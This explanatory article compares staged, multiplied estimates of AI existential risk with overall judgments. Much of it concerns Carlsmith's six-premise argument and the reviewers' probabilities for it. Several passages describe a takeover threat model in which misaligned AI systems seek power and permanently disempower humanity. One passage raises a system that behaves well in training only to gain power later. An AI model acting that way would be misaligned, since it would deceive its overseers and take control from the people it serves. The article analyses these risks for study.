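# AI existential risk estimates: multiplied steps compared with overall judgments

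## How a staged estimate works and what a gap can mean

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the related term existential risk in 2002, wrote of outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares the two definitions. Human extinction would count under either. So would some futures in which humanity survives, even indefinitely, but never realises its potential, as EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* points out.

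Researchers and forecasters estimate the risk of such a catastrophe from AI in two ways. In a staged estimate, they split a scenario into steps, give each step a probability assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities to get the product. In an overall judgment, they give a probability for the catastrophe directly. The same person sometimes does both and gets two different numbers. The gap is the overall judgment minus the product. A positive gap could mean that multiplying understated the risk or that the overall judgment overstated it.

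### The chain rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation P(B|A) stands for the probability of B given A. The chain rule links conditional probabilities to the probability that several events all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the probability that a town below a dam will flood without warning within ten years. The engineer estimates a 50% chance of a record storm that fills the reservoir. If that happens, there is a 20% chance that the floodgates jam, and if they jam, a 45% chance that the warning sirens also fail. The probability of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.045, or 4.5%. Out of 1,000 such decades, 500 would have the storm, 100 of those would also have jammed gates, and 45 of those 100 would also have failed sirens.

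This procedure is appealing because each step is an easier question than the whole. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which applies methods from older safety-critical industries to AI, treats decomposition as a basic principle for handling uncertainty. Assessors break a complex scenario into parts small enough to model one at a time, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each. A reader who disagrees with the total can then find the step they disagree with.

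Small errors compound when steps are multiplied. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 90%, the product is 53%. An assessor who puts each step at 80% gets 26%, half the right answer, though a ten-point difference looks minor on any single step. Errors on the high side compound just as fast, so multiplication alone does not favour low numbers. The size of the overall error depends on whether the errors lean the same way. On a logarithmic scale, the errors add, so six equal errors in one direction total six times a single error, while six independent errors with no common direction typically total only about 2.4 times (the square root of six). Critics of staged estimates therefore need to explain why the steps would all err on the low side.

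### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky offered several such reasons in his 2016 post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He wrote about Nate Silver's six-stage forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and he criticized the general practice of listing stages, multiplying their probabilities, and presenting the small result as a finding.

His main complaint is that the chain rule requires conditional probabilities, but people tend to update too little and supply something closer to unconditional ones. In the dam example, suppose half of all operators maintain their equipment and half neglect it. Under careful operators, the gates jam in 5% of record storms and the sirens fail 10% of the time. Under negligent ones, the figures are 35% and 50%. Nothing else links the two failures. Across all dams, gates jam in 20% of record storms and sirens fail 30%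 of the time. But a jammed gate is evidence about the operator. Seven out of eight dams with jammed gates belong to negligent operators, so the sirens at dams with jammed gates fail 45% of the time. An engineer who multiplies by the general figure of 30% gets 3%, when the right answer is 4.5%. If later steps depend on the same hidden cause, the underestimate grows with each one.

Yudkowsky thinks people can know the rule and still go wrong, because they change their minds less when they imagine an unlikely step coming true than when they watch it come true. A reader's comment under the post gives an example from cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. One published staged estimate implied a chance of only about 3% that the freezing and long storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and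 successful business, which would also reduce most of the later obstacles to revival. An estimator would have to account for that in every remaining step.

Another of Yudkowsky's reasons is that people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities. For six steps to multiply out to 90%, each needs a probability of about 98.3%, and few people feel justified in giving six probabilities that high. Yudkowsky thought the problem was worst among people who had read the research on overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust their own estimates of 90% or more. He added that a "motivated skeptic" will be tempted to list more stages, and with enough of them can make the probability of anything appear close to zero.

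In laboratory studies, people on average avoid values close to 0 or 1, so they judge high probabilities too low and low ones too high. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) calls this perhaps the most fundamental bias in probability judgment. It supports Yudkowsky's objection only in part, because a pull towards 50% lowers the product when the true step probabilities are high but raises it when they are low. If six steps each have a true probability of 10% but are judged at 20%, the product is 64 times too large. The objection is strongest for long lists of individually likely steps, which a sceptic also produces by splitting one step into several.

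The last item in the account is that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so some of the listed events need not happen at all. Yudkowsky concluded by saying that he had never used this style of reasoning and advising others against it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia-style version of the argument, is more guarded and calls the fallacy "purported". It adds that such estimates may be more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy, the opposite error.

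The cryonics estimate, which Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example, came from Jeff Kaufman. Kaufman, who publishes as jefftk, replied within days in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. He knew of no other route to revival worth counting. He also wasn't looking for a reason to reject cryonics, since he wanted it to work and had decided, before building the model, the probability at which he would sign up. He acknowledged that his first version had contained so many categories of "other" failure that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failing, which he corrected in a later version. He also agreed that it is really hard to reason as if one had seen the earlier steps happen, and counted this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

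Kaufman still defended staging as a good tool in general, because someone estimating something large and uncertain has little to go on, and building the model forces them to think through the steps. Businesses constantly estimate what share of potential customers will buy by multiplying the rates at each stage, and according to Kaufman this works much better than a single undivided guess. The method succeeds there under easier conditions, since a business can watch thousands of people pass through each stage and nobody has watched a civilisation pass through any. Kaufman also observed that Yudkowsky had offered only two examples of failure, far too few to show whether the method helps or hurts, and asked readers for more. A commenter who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is one person's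 recollection, but it is some evidence against the idea that the method is hopeless.

Other critics objected to the word "fallacy". By the chain rule, correct conditional probabilities always multiply to the correct probability of the whole chain. The mistakes Yudkowsky described are using wrong inputs or treating the chain as the only route, and the name makes it easy to dismiss an estimate for having stages without identifying a wrong number in it. Carlsmith (2021) multiplies six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He acknowledges all three of the main problems, but argues in defence that a bias in one method of estimation does not make another method better. A direct forecast can hide how many separate things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many conditions.

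Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a similar criticism of a staged estimate by the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger had defended himself in advance by saying that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier steps, and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. Harms replied that stating the condition is not the same as updating on it, and that choosing a cautious middling number at each step defeats the purpose of imagining that step in detail. His example errs in the opposite direction from Silver's forecast. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, a figure that feels modest for any one year, it has a 63% chance of dying from it over the whole period. The steps being multiplied are chances of survival, so setting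 them too cautiously overstates the risk.

### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction of events can never be more probable than any one of them, because every case in which A and B both happen is a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

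Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate each statement from 1 to 9, which removes the forced choice. The feminist bank teller averaged 5.6 and the bank teller 3.5. When the plain statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the feminist bank teller higher. An imaginary $10 bet brought the error rate to 56%. Training helped more, with 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses making the error. The effect was still present when Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put the question to 2,058 Americans. Separate groups rated each statement on a six-point scale, and the feminist bank teller scored 3.38, against 2.43 for the bank teller.

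A less famous experiment in the 1983 paper is more relevant to estimates of catastrophe. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 0.47% against 0.14%, even though its event was narrower. The invasion provided a cause for the suspension, which made it seem more likely. Adding plausible steps to a scenario can therefore make it more convincing even as it becomes less probable.

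A detailed account of how AI might destroy humanity's prospects could therefore lift an overall judgment above what its parts support, though the experiments do not quite establish this. Someone who accepts the dam engineer's three steps and then puts the whole event at 8% contradicts the product of 4.5%, but has not judged a conjunction likelier than one of its parts, because 8% is still below the 50% for the storm and the 10% for the storm and jammed gates together. Most positive gaps need involve no worse an error than that. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that thinking in scenarios leads people to underestimate outcomes that can come about in many separately unlikely ways, which would make an overall judgment too low. Psychologists also still dispute the cause of the Linda result. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* lists three families of explanation: judging by resemblance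 to a stereotype, misreading the wording, and using rules of thumb that work well enough in a noisy world.

### What the sign of a gap leaves open

Percentage points are a poor measure of gaps between probabilities of very different sizes. A one-point rise doubles a 1% risk but hardly changes a 50% risk. The log-odds of a probability x, written L(x), is the natural logarithm of x/(1−x). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is a change of 0.70, about the same as going from 50% to 67%.

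Let h be a person's overall judgment and m the product of the same person's steps. Let p be the true probability, in the sense of the one that the available evidence supports when nobody makes an error. Adding and subtracting L(p) splits the gap into two parts:

L(h) − L(m) = [L(h) − L(p)] + [L(p) − L(m)]

The left bracket is how far the overall judgment lies above the truth, and the right bracket is how far the product lies below it. The gap can be positive because h is too high or because m is too low. Anyone can calculate the gap from published numbers, but the two brackets depend on p, which nobody knows.

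Take an overall judgment of 10% and a product of 2%, a gap of about 1.7. Any value of p will fit:

| True probability p | Overall judgment (10%) above p | Product (2%) below p |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | −0.70 |
| 2% | 1.69 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.69 |
| 20% | −0.81 | 2.51 |

When the product of the steps is 2% and the overall judgment is 10%, the gap alone doesn't show which estimate is wrong. If the correct probability is 2%, only the overall judgment is wrong, and if it is 10%, only the product is. Both estimates are too high if the correct probability is 1%, and too low if it is 20%. A gap of zero doesn't show that the estimates are right either, since both can be wrong by the same amount.

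The same bias can produce a positive gap either by making the product too low or by making the overall judgment too high. Zhu and colleagues suppose that people judge a probability by calling to mind N cases, remembered or imagined, and then hedge towards the middle because N is small. A person whose underlying belief is P will on average report (N × P + β)/(N + 2β), where β sets the strength of the hedge. Their model treats conditional probabilities in the same way, and it explains the conjunction fallacy by supposing that people call up fewer cases for conjunctions and so hedge more. For illustration, suppose that N is 10, β is 1 and the person's underlying beliefs are correct. If each of six steps has a probability of 90%, the person reports 83% for each, which gives a product of 33%, but correctly judges the whole at 53%. If each step has a probability of 50%, the person reports every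 step correctly and gets the right product, 1.6%, but judges the whole at nearly 10%.

Probability theory doesn't show which estimate is right either. Tversky and Kahneman note that it only constrains how judgments relate to one another. If two estimates for the same event conflict, at least one has to change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the success rate of one type of AI-assisted cyberattack at 0.60 from end-to-end evidence and 0.084 from multiplied phases, and leaves the conflict as an open modelling question.

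### Gaps without any error of judgment

The formula assumes that h and m are estimates of the same event, made by the same person using two separate methods. Published estimates often don't meet these conditions, and then a gap can be present or absent even though nobody has misjudged anything.

Omitted routes are the most common case. The product is the probability of the listed chain, but the catastrophe may also happen when a premise is false. For example, an earthquake could flood the town in dry weather. If such routes add 1.5 percentage points to the engineer's 4.5%, an overall judgment of 6% and the product are both correct, and the gap between them is 0.3 in log-odds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) allows for this by writing existential risk as a listed pathway plus a remainder. Carlsmith likewise describes estimates from his premises as lower bounds,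 since somebody might, for instance, build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that one premise requires. Omitting routes is a mistake only if an author presents the product as the whole risk.

The two numbers may also refer to different events. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live in material comfort but have no say over the long-term future. A product for extinction alone should differ from an overall judgment for any of the three. The numbers should also differ if the product stops at 2070 and the judgment has no end date, or if the product covers only AI systems that escape control and the judgment also includes people who use AI as a weapon.

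A group can show a gap even when every member is consistent, because averaging each step across members and then multiplying can give a different result from averaging the members' own products. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Each forecaster's product is 9%, and each also states 9% overall. But the average for each step is 50%, so the group product is 25%, well above what either member believes. If instead one forecaster gives 90% to both steps and the other gives 10% to both, their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, while the group product is still 25%. The group's gap is negative in the first case and positive in the second.

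Some authors multiply the probabilities of their steps and publish the result as their overall judgment. The gap between the two numbers is then always zero, however wrong the steps may be. Others may work backwards, adjusting the steps until they multiply to a total they already believed, which also makes the gap zero. Agreement between the two numbers counts as evidence only if the author formed the overall judgment separately.

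## Carlsmith's report: six premises and a product of 5 percent

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith released *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. His argument covers one kind of catastrophe, in which people build AI systems with goals nobody intended, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any goal, and humanity permanently loses control to them. Reviewers and professional forecasters later assigned their own probabilities to his premises.

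### The six premises

Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to pursue objectives, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith counts an APS system as misaligned if it seeks power in unintended ways in situations it actually meets, so a system that would do so only in situations that never arise counts as aligned.

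These are the premises, with his 2021 probabilities and his main reasons:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. This was his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. He expected planning and strategic awareness to be very useful for many tasks, though collections of specialised systems might do the same work.
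3. Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy: 40%. Developers can select for good behaviour without controlling or understanding a system's objectives, but they have decades to improve, and testing should expose many problems.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%. If premises 2 and 3 hold, he expected the less responsible developers to take the risk, though smaller accidents would probably have given some warning.
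5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%. A trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but a world that had let things go that far would already be in serious trouble.
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%. He had not thought about this premise very much, but considered it very likely that an involuntary loss of control would ruin most of what the future could have been worth.

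Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The first two multiply to 52%, the first three to 20.8%, the first four to 13.5% and the first five to 5.4%. The product of all six is 5.14%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

### What he added, and how firmly he held it

Carlsmith then said that he would probably raise the figure "by a percentage point or two" to account for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. Besides the systems built out of curiosity, he mentioned misaligned systems that don't look attractive to deploy but that someone deploys unintentionally, and systems that seek power without meeting the full APS definition. The increase would make his overall judgment about 6% to 7%, which is 0.2 to 0.35 higher in log-odds than the 5% product. He called the adjustment "especially unprincipled" and kept 5% as his headline figure. Neither figure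 covers people using AI to seize power for themselves, or misalignment that doesn't involve power-seeking.

Carlsmith was less precise about omitted routes in the online discussion of the draft. He wrote that premises 4 to 6 follow from almost any catastrophe of this kind, so if one happens despite a false premise, that premise is most likely 2 or 3. He doubted that such scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10.3%, twice the product, without any error in the six steps. So by his own account of what the premises leave out, a gap of 0.75 in log-odds between the product and an overall judgment could arise without bias in either method.

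Uncertainty about the steps matters more than any of these adjustments. When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% (0.1% in the first public draft) to about 40%. Inputs don't have to be extreme to produce that range, since six steps of 46% multiply to just under 1% and six steps of 86% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. A gap of one or two percentage points is tiny compared with that variation, and Carlsmith acknowledged this when he wrote that small differences were "in the noise anyway".

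### The biases he listed

Carlsmith names three dangers of multiplying premises, all of which Yudkowsky's post also describes: failing to update on the earlier premises, being reluctant to give very high probabilities, and omitting some routes to catastrophe. He adds a percentage point or two to his estimate to account for the omitted routes.

Failure to update is hardest to check from outside. Premise 5 is a good place to look for it, because a civilisation's having already allowed a trillion dollars of damage is evidence about its ability to contain these systems. Carlsmith's explanation takes this evidence into account, but whether 40% gives it enough weight is a matter of judgment that can't be checked from the arithmetic.

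Reluctance to give probabilities near 100% can explain only a little of Carlsmith's low result. He gave his highest probabilities to the second premise, at 80%, and the sixth, at 95%. If both were certain, the product would rise only from about 5% to 6.8%. Most of the reduction comes from the two premises at 40% and the two at 65%. Those estimates may be too low, but a habit of avoiding numbers near 100% would explain that only if he privately thought those premises were close to certain.

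Carlsmith also worried that short arguments can leave conditions unstated, so in an appendix he suggested splitting the six premises further to reveal any hidden conditions, though he did not attempt this.

Carlsmith also tried, "hazily", to allow for two broader doubts in the probabilities he reported. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong. Also, most of the people he talked to about the subject were discussing it because they were worried about it. If he succeeded, the six numbers already reflect some general scepticism about the conclusion, and the product is less separate from an overall judgment than it looks.

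### The appendix as a test

In an appendix, Carlsmith restated the argument with only three premises to counter the second bias, and possibly the first: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.55%, which he again rounds to about 5%.

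Carlsmith's short list of premises gave 4.55%, slightly less than the 5.14% from the long list. If the length of the long list had pulled his answer down, the short list should have given a higher one. The short list should give a higher answer even for someone with no biases, because it drops the requirement for strong incentives. Taken literally, the two figures break the conjunction rule, because they make the narrower event more likely than the broader one. Rounding is enough to explain this, since a last step of 23% instead of 20% would raise the short list's answer to 5.2%.

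The appendix also has two "positive" versions, which ask for the probability that things go well. In the shorter one, the chance that APS systems don't become feasible is 35%, the chance that alignment isn't much harder is 65%, and the chance that no catastrophic disempowerment follows is 80%. These are 100% minus each of the earlier figures. Catastrophe is avoided if the chain breaks at any point:

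0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.9545

This is necessarily 1 minus 0.0455. The six-premise positive version likewise gives 94.86%, or 1 minus 0.0514. Neither positive version adds any information to the negative versions.

Positive wording could be a useful test if someone answered the questions afresh, because people often give different numbers when a question is reversed. But Carlsmith says he tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions, and that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", but doubted that it did much to reduce bias. The agreement around 5% shows that he could express one opinion in four forms, so an independent check would need people who had not seen the six-premise version.

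### Bensinger's objection

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the 5% in the online discussion of the draft. Even with the extra point or two, Carlsmith was about 94% confident that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070. To Bensinger, the world already looked like one in which it would happen unless there was some exciting surprise. He asked what evidence could raise the estimate above 6% if the existing evidence couldn't. He thought that someone who studied a question long and carefully should not end up 94% confident of the wrong answer through ordinary mistakes. An error that large would suggest a problem with the method, and his first guess was the multiple-stage fallacy.

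Bensinger acknowledged the obvious reply that someone can study an urn containing balls of seventeen colours for months and still be right to expect that the next ball won't be magenta. His own view rested on a different conditional question. He put existential catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences are as opaque as the models of 2020 and nothing has upended the world order by then. He had no unconditional figure that felt as stable to him.

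He also suspected that some people who privately thought the risk was 25% or 70% might look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%, so as not to sound like cranks. He said he didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith. If it did, the product and the overall judgment would both be too low, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Carlsmith replied that he was open to 5% being too low or too high. Bensinger had demanded a method that would detect a coming catastrophe, and Carlsmith answered with an example. If Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, someone should give his next prediction a low probability, even if it is going to be right. This is a good answer to the demand as Bensinger stated it, since events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 6% still happen 6% of the time, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's 6% was calibrated.

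He also wrote that his estimate would rise if he found that his reasons for doubt did not apply, for instance if safer, more specialised systems could not do most of the work people want from AI. It would also rise if a higher figure came from a large and established body of experts with models as good as those of climate science, or from forecasters with a record of correctly predicting catastrophes of this type decades ahead.

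Carlsmith predicted that people who disagreed strongly with his total would mostly disagree about the premises or give more weight to scenarios outside them, and that few would accept his six numbers and object only to multiplying them. Nate Soares, who later reviewed the report, did object to the format itself.

Others in the discussion described ways that estimates can be too low or too high. One participant argued that a low starting point is reasonable because most events as specific as this one never happen, but that estimates come out too low when they miss a cause shared by several steps, such as competent people trying hard to bring something about. Another, with forecasting experience, said that forecasters often overestimate the chance of a dramatic event when an early sign of it appears, such as a clash between two countries that might lead to war, and that working through the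 remaining steps usually lowers their estimates. He added that listing several routes to an outcome, each "not-too-improbable", can lead people to estimates that are too high.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that a decomposition like Carlsmith's tends to give lower estimates, either because the method is biased or because the catastrophe really does need several things to go wrong. He was uneasy about correcting for the first possibility and ignoring the second, and suggested dividing some probability between them. He leaned towards the second.

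### The total after 2021

Less than a year after publishing the draft, Carlsmith had roughly doubled his estimate. In a talk at Harvard in March 2022 (*Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*), he said that his numbers had gone up, "especially for premises two through five", and that his total was now somewhere above 10%. He had not settled on exact new values. In May he added notes to the original report giving the same total, but left the six old probabilities unchanged.

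Moderate changes could produce the increase. If premises 1 and 6 stay at 65% and 95%, and premises 2 to 5 move to 95%, 50%, 75% and 50%, the product is 11%. These values are only illustrative, but they show that Carlsmith could have passed 10% while still multiplying the premises. When asked about his confidence after the talk, he gave "above 10%" as his probability that all six premises were true. If so, the product had risen along with the total.

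During the talk, Carlsmith said he worried that having many premises might be lowering his estimate, but he did not say that this was why he had raised it. He also said that in some moods his estimate could reach 40% or higher, whereas the report had said it varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Carlsmith's later statements give totals without new numbers for the steps. He cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. When he announced the shorter version in March 2023, he quoted its conclusion, which puts the risk within his lifetime at "greater than 10%". There he describes the steps in words. He calls the arrival of powerful AI agents "more likely than not", expects strong incentives, and considers the difficulty of alignment, catastrophic deployment and the failure to contain it all "plausible". Later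 in 2023, he still used his premise probabilities from 2021 to compare his views with those of superforecasters.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's entire future. Carlsmith wrote it in November 2025, as he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The estimate has no end date and isn't limited to the six premises, so it may not describe the same event as his earlier figures.

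The 2022 total of at least 10% is at least 0.72 higher in log-odds than the 2021 product of 5.14%. Most of that difference could come from Carlsmith changing his mind about the premises, as he said he had. His published numbers show the gap between product and total only for 2021, when he multiplied six probabilities and added a percentage point or two.

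## The twelve reviewers: most totals were calculated, and three people doubted theirs

Carlsmith's own figures could not show whether multiplying had lowered his estimate. Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the draft and give their own probabilities for the six premises. Carlsmith (2021) published ten of these reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* on 16 December 2021, then added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist, declined to make the review public in that format.

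The twelve reviewers are not a sample of expert opinion. Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached a few of them because it expected them to disagree with him, in either direction, and wanted to hear the best objections. It approached others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few more volunteered after a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Finding out what machine learning researchers in particular thought was not a priority.

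### What Open Philanthropy asked

Reviewers received a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, in which they commented on each part of the report and gave a rough probability for each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Near the end, Open Philanthropy reprinted Carlsmith's six probabilities, his total of about 5% and his range from 0.1% to 40%, and asked whether anything looked unreasonable. After that, it asked for the reviewer's own overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true".

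The form had a separate question for the overall probability. Its wording made the answer comparable with the product of the six premise probabilities, since both cover the same event and neither should include routes that bypass a premise. But the reviewers had just written down those six probabilities, the form gave a product as Carlsmith's overall estimate, and nobody had asked them to answer without multiplying.

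Several reviewers multiplied their probabilities for the individual premises to get a total. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, answered the final question with "My answers imply a probability of .4%." Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, listed the three premises where he differed from Carlsmith and got about 0.5%, or 1.3% using Carlsmith's probability for the first premise. Lifland wrote out the multiplication of his six numbers.

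Superforecasters who later reviewed the same report also answered a question about whether their multiplied estimate differed significantly from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith reproduces the question in a footnote to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The twelve earlier reviewers did not have to answer it, so we know what they thought of their multiplied estimates only where they volunteered it.

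### The products recomputed

The table gives each reviewer's probabilities, their product, and the total that Carlsmith recorded for that reviewer.

| Reviewer | 1. Feasible by 2070 | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment much harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.52% | 0.5% |
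| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.41% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | none | 95% | 95% for 4 to 6 together | | | 77% | above 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
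| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99% | 50% | none | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | incomplete | below 0.001% |

Nate Soares used Carlsmith's three-premise version. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave no number for the last premise, so his product is calculated as if that premise were certain. The second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, skipped premise 3 and gave only upper or lower limits for four others. If the missing number and the two lower limits are set to 100%, the product is still below 0.0005%, consistent with the reviewer's stated total.

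Of the eleven products, only Daniel Kokotajlo's differs clearly from the reviewer's stated total. Wallace's total is 1.2 times his product, a gap of 0.16 in log-odds, and Levinstein's gap is 0.06. The first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, gave a total slightly below the product, a gap of −0.13. Rounding could easily produce gaps this small, and they run in both directions.

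Several reviewers calculated their totals from the steps, so the agreement between the totals and the products of the steps is no evidence that either is sound. The philosopher David Thorstad's total is about one in 4.5 million, which matches the product of his steps to the single digit he gave. It seems very unlikely that he arrived at that figure by intuition.

Aschenbrenner's total matches the product of his six numbers because he calculated it from them, so the match does not reveal a likely mistake in his form. He thought that people would stop an AI with terrible objectives, so any system that did take over would probably be only subtly misaligned, perhaps maximising economic output with some loss of opera. At premise 5, he said that his 20% mostly covered disempowerment that would be catastrophic. At premise 6, he halved the result by giving a 50% chance that disempowerment would be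 a catastrophe. If premise 5 already leaves out the harmless cases, part of that halving removes them a second time. His other reason for the 50%, that an AI might have better values than people do, could still justify some reduction. Without any reduction at premise 6, his product would be 1.04%, twice what he reported. Aschenbrenner himself said that the last few steps did not suit his view very well.

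The reviewers' numbers were not fully independent of Carlsmith's either, because all of them had read a report that gave his probabilities. Aschenbrenner agreed with his 80% for incentives. He wrote "I'll accept Joe's 40% here" at the next premise and much the same about the 65% after that, so half of his inputs are Carlsmith's. Four of the eleven reviewers who gave a number for incentives chose 80%. Some of them might have picked such a round number without any prompting, but the form did little to prevent anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has already seen.

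### How far apart the reviewers were

In the online discussion under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post announcing the draft, Carlsmith said he wanted people to be able to agree or disagree with him at a fairly fine-grained level. The reviews allow that. Kokotajlo's product is 107 times Garfinkel's. Their differences on premise 3 account for a factor of 5, those on premise 5 for a factor of 3.2, those on premise 1 for a factor of 2.6, and those on the other three premises together for a factor of about 2.6. Kokotajlo's stated total is only 1.5 times his own product, so the reviewers' views about AI matter far more here than any effect of multiplying.

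Thorstad's total is the most extreme, almost entirely because he gave 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. If he had given both 40%, as Carlsmith did, his product would have been 0.7%, close to Aschenbrenner's. Several comments under the published reviews were about his figure. One reader had laughed out loud at it and recommended calibration training. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone spreading belief over millions of possibilities must give most of them tiny probabilities, but also found some of the numbers in the table ridiculous.

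Thorstad had asked for a stronger positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps achieve nearly any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that the leading defences of the claim do not establish one. That is a reason to lower premise 3, but it doesn't by itself justify one in a thousand, because a claim that nobody has established may still be true. His total therefore depends on great confidence at two steps, and since he calculated it from those steps, it cannot show whether he would have been equally confident when judging the argument as a whole.

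### Garfinkel's surprise

Garfinkel said his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was about premise 3. He found it hard to imagine that training with human feedback would accidentally produce an AI able to conquer the world, because the people giving feedback would have to keep rewarding visibly terrible behaviour along the way. Planes can crash by accident, but trousers would explode only if someone deliberately made them explosive, for example by pouring gunpowder into the pockets. Garfinkel thought it was an open question whether an AI that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers. Carlsmith replied that he worried less about people rewarding bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour from a system that behaved well only to gain power later.

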